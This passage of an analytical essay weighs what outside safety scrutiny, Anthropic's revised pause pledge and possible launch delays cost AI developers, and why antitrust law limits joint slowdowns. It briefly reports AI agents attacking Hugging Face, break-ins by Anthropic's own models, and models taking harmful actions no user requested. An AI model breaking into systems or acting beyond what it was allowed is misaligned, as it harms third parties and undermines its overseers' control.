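The risk to trade secrets is harder to estimate. No embedded evaluator is publicly known to have passed a secret to a rival, but the arrangements are too new for this to prove much. Rivals can also learn from a model by paying to use it. According to Mint, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI developers who train their own models on its models' answers. On nine months' revenue, that is around $2 billion. However, an evaluator may see how Anthropic trained the model, while those customers see only its answers.

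Candid findings can also help plaintiffs, as California's use of OpenAI's own reports shows. Anthropic faces a similar risk, as a coalition of advocacy groups is suing it and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

### The pause pledge Anthropic dropped

Delay and falling behind competitors are the remaining drawbacks of scrutiny, and they led Anthropic to rewrite its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe (Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). But it allowed some loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly reckless developer racing ahead.

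Version 3.0 replaced the pledge in February 2026. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would now pause only if it were leading the field and the risk of catastrophe were material. The new version also introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against.

Suppose tests show that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that the safeguards don't work. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop until it fixed them. Under the 2026 policy, it would first judge for itself whether it was ahead of its rivals. If OpenAI had a similar model, the policy would not require Anthropic to pause, though it could still choose to.

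Anthropic's stated reason was that a pause by one company would not make anyone safer. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that making such commitments alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The new policy adds that if careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This safety argument and the commercial one both rest on the fact that a company falls behind when it pauses, so the two motives are very hard to tell apart. The old pledge had not visibly hurt the business. Tech Trenches puts Anthropic's value at about $4 billion in September 2023, and by February 2026 investors had valued it at $380 billion. But Anthropic is not publicly known to have paused under it. Keeping the pledge would have begun to hurt the business only as models got closer to the danger thresholds, which is also when it would have been most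 useful.

Anthropic has paid for other safety positions. It clashed with the Pentagon in early 2026 over military uses of its models, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article from June, calls the cost "real and continuing". The dispute concerned what customers may do with a model rather than whether outsiders may inspect one, but it counts against the view that Anthropic gives up any principle that costs money.

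On the day of the stock market listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models, and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This sounds a lot like the old promise. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus, published weeks earlier, as offering to slow down only if the whole industry does. Amodei's promise can be consistent with that reading if Anthropic holds back its own unsafe models but otherwise keeps up with its rivals. The February policy does not require Anthropic to hold back even those models, so for now the promise depends on the chief executive.

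### Illustration: a two-week launch delay

A company that delays a new model by two weeks loses the extra revenue the model would have earned in that time, less whatever it recovers later. Customers keep paying for its existing models, so it doesn't lose all of its revenue for those two weeks.

The illustration makes two assumptions:

- The new model would have raised revenue by 10% from its first day.
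- Half of the lost extra revenue comes back later, because some customers postpone a project and don't cancel it.

The cost is then two weeks' revenue × 10% × 50%.

| Company and revenue figure | How reliable the figure is | Two weeks' revenue | Extra revenue from the new model | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, $16.96 billion from July to September | From its stock market filing | $2.6 billion | $258 million | $129 million |
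| OpenAI, $50 billion a year | Roughly what its finance chief has said in public; a projection, not a year's actual revenue | $1.9 billion | $192 million | $96 million |
| OpenAI, $70 billion a year | Unconfirmed, and probably too high | $2.7 billion | $268 million | $134 million |

The Anthropic figure comes from The Tech Portal. The $50 billion figure comes from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report. Unnamed sources say that figure had hardly changed by the end of November. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September, also citing unnamed sources.

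The 10% is a guess, and OpenAI's recent launches show how much it can vary. GPT-6.2 got a lacklustre reception and revenue stayed flat, so a delay would have cost almost nothing. Sales surged after GPT-6. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, which implies an increase of about $20 billion a year. GPT-6 came out only in September, so it can't have caused all of this growth. Even if it had, two weeks of the extra revenue would come to about $0.8 billion, less than half of OpenAI's total revenue for those two weeks.

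Losing customers permanently to rivals could cost a company more than the delay itself. If Anthropic's two-week delay drove away customers who account for 1% of its revenue, it would lose about another $670 million over a year, roughly five times the figure in the table. The loss depends on what rivals release in the meantime, and a delay costs more when a competitor has just launched a better model.

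OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra may have been expensive. The company held the model back in late September, and by the end of November its annualised revenue was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, a gap of about $1 billion a month. If the delay caused the whole gap, the illustration is much too optimistic. But the Wall Street Journal's sources mainly blame the reception of GPT-6.2, and the internal outlook may have been unrealistic.

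Anthropic has enough cash to get through a delay of two weeks or even two months in launching a model, but a delay of a year could threaten the company if rivals kept releasing models. Its commitments to buy or lease computing power and other infrastructure include $69.8 billion due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It has to pay most of these bills whether or not it launches a model.

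### How customers have reacted

Customers seem to care less about bad safety news than companies might fear. OpenAI's revenue surged in the same quarter that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company says its annualised revenue from businesses doubled. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models, and its revenue still grew by 47% that quarter.

Anthropic's growth slowed after a quarter in which its revenue more than doubled, from $4.73 billion to about $11.6 billion (Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026)). Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to problems with data retention on its Fable model, several unpopular versions of Opus, and strong competition from Astra. The federal government also suspended Anthropic's two most powerful models on 12 June. None of these explanations involves customers objecting to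 the break-ins or to outside evaluation.

The same figures from Anthropic's filing don't show that scrutiny wins customers. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought the company at least $100,000 in the year to September, but they may have chosen it for its coding tools rather than its safety record. There is also no publicly known case of a large buyer choosing one frontier developer over another because of an outside evaluator's report. Buyers have had little to compare, because both leading companies had serious incidents this year and the first reports from embedded evaluators are still to come. A report on whether an agent will stay out of patient or payment records might matter more to a hospital or bank.

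### The share offerings

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. A private sale to six technology companies brought the total to $107.3 billion. METR had recently reported that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast its research was accelerating, but this didn't prevent the sale. Anthropic raised this much after accepting embedded evaluators, so it has not suffered an obvious penalty for accepting them, although investors may have bought the shares for the revenue growth and ignored the evaluators.

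Anthropic's shares closed just above $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They closed below $83 the following Tuesday (Teleborsa, 2026, *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027*), and by early December they were 45% above that price. Teleborsa links the fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares at a time of growing questions about AI safety. At the offer price, a 1% move in the shares is worth about $11 billion, more than 80 times the cost of the delay in the illustration. For a listed company, how investors interpret a delay could therefore matter far more than the lost sales.

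OpenAI is still private. It applied confidentially for a listing in June, but three months later Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 debut, and the company is now aiming for the first half of 2027. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), on 1 December it was still trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after weak demand made it drop a plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. Investors who spoke to the Financial Times compared its quarterly operating loss of about $13.5 billion with Anthropic's $567 million. These concerns are financial, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's four outside assessors put investors off. California's lawsuit can't have helped, but the reports on the fundraising give other reasons for the weak demand.

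Analysts treat governance as a factor in the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation. PitchBook (2026), writing before the filing became public, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 but thought the filing could move it anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. It asked, among other things, whether the founders would have control and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would survive. PitchBook was judging how governance might affect the value of the shares, and a structure can score well on that without making any model safer.

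### What Anthropic told investors about safety

OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls its capital and governance structure "novel" on the first page. It also describes the trustees as people with expertise in fields that include AI safety, which overstates their expertise, judging by the backgrounds of the current four.

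Anthropic's IPO filing lists 88 risks over 93 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. The first risk listed is that Anthropic's models have already behaved in ways nobody intended, including harmful actions that no user asked for. Anthropic also warns that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and may get them wrong (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*), and that people could sue it over harm its models cause (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

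These warnings are partly legal protection, since shareholders will find it harder to claim they weren't warned if a model does something terrible. Mowshowitz thinks the filing still downplays the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, because the company wants to look as normal as possible to investors. If he is right, the share sale made Anthropic disclose more about its finances and founders but gave it a reason to be less frank about its mission.

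Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each company would therefore benefit if evaluators found a dangerous flaw at a rival, even though it would rather not pay for the same inspection itself.

### Insurance, regulation and recruitment

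Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that documenting safety work can save a developer money. Their main evidence is a study of nuclear power that consulted judges, lawyers and insurers. It found that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its legal liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. They also cite a 1932 case in which an American court blamed the owners of tugboats that had no working radio, even though most other tugs had none. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, an AI company can't excuse a missing safeguard by pointing out that its rivals lack it too. An independent report could help the company prove that it took reasonable care.

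The comparison with nuclear power has limits. American law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability, so insurers have good reason to inspect them and can estimate the worst case. AI developers have no such requirement or cap. In 2025 several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Financial Times reported that year that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. A lower premium for accepting embedded evaluators would be better evidence than anything the companies say about themselves, but no insurer is publicly known to have offered one to a frontier company.

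Openness doesn't seem to have earned companies much goodwill from governments. Anthropic published long risk reports and still had two models suspended in June, and the FTC is investigating it along with its rivals. California has so far sued only OpenAI, perhaps partly because Anthropic has been more open.

The evidence on recruitment is also thin. Jan Leike's move to Anthropic is one example, but most engineers don't explain their choice of employer in public, and pay matters too.

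Preventing incidents is a more convincing gain. Suppose a serious incident would cost Anthropic $2 billion in compensation, penalties and lost work. A review that delays a launch by two weeks, at a cost of $129 million, would pay for itself if it made such an incident about 6.5 percentage points less likely, which is a lot to expect from one review. The required reduction would be smaller if evaluators worked alongside staff without delaying the launch, and far smaller if the company had to pay for all the harm it could do to other people.

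### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

A joint delay would protect careful companies from losing customers, but the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price fixing and agreements to limit output, without asking whether they did any good. A deal not to release a model before June looks a lot like a limit on output, because customers would have fewer new models to choose from and the companies would face less pressure to cut prices. Anyone who loses money as a result can sue for three times the loss.

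Good intentions are not a defence under competition law. An American engineers' society argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. European law can be just as strict. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their cars would clean diesel exhaust, although they had not fixed any prices.

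The risk depends on what the companies do together:

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Very low, because it has no agreement with anyone |
| They warn each other about a security flaw | Low, if they don't discuss prices or plans |
| They agree on how to test for a danger | Moderate; a court would weigh the benefits to customers against the harm to competition |
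| They agree when to release models or how fast to train them | High |
| They ask Congress to impose a delay on everyone | Very low, because the law protects lobbying |

Anthropic's position is delicate because saying it will slow down if its rivals do is something like making them an offer, and Altman publicly agreed with Amodei the day his essay came out. The plaintiffs suing over an alleged agreement to "pace" development may point to that exchange. The companies can reply that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 and still wants to catch up with Anthropic, while firms that had successfully conspired to slow down would not usually behave this way.

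The government could remove much of the risk. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a legal defence when they carry out a government-sponsored voluntary agreement for national defence.

Embedded evaluators might also help by reporting when a company has held back an unsafe model. Each rival could then consider that in making its own decision, which is legal as long as there is no agreement between them. The reports would have to leave out future launch dates, because an exchange of plans between competitors can be evidence of a conspiracy.
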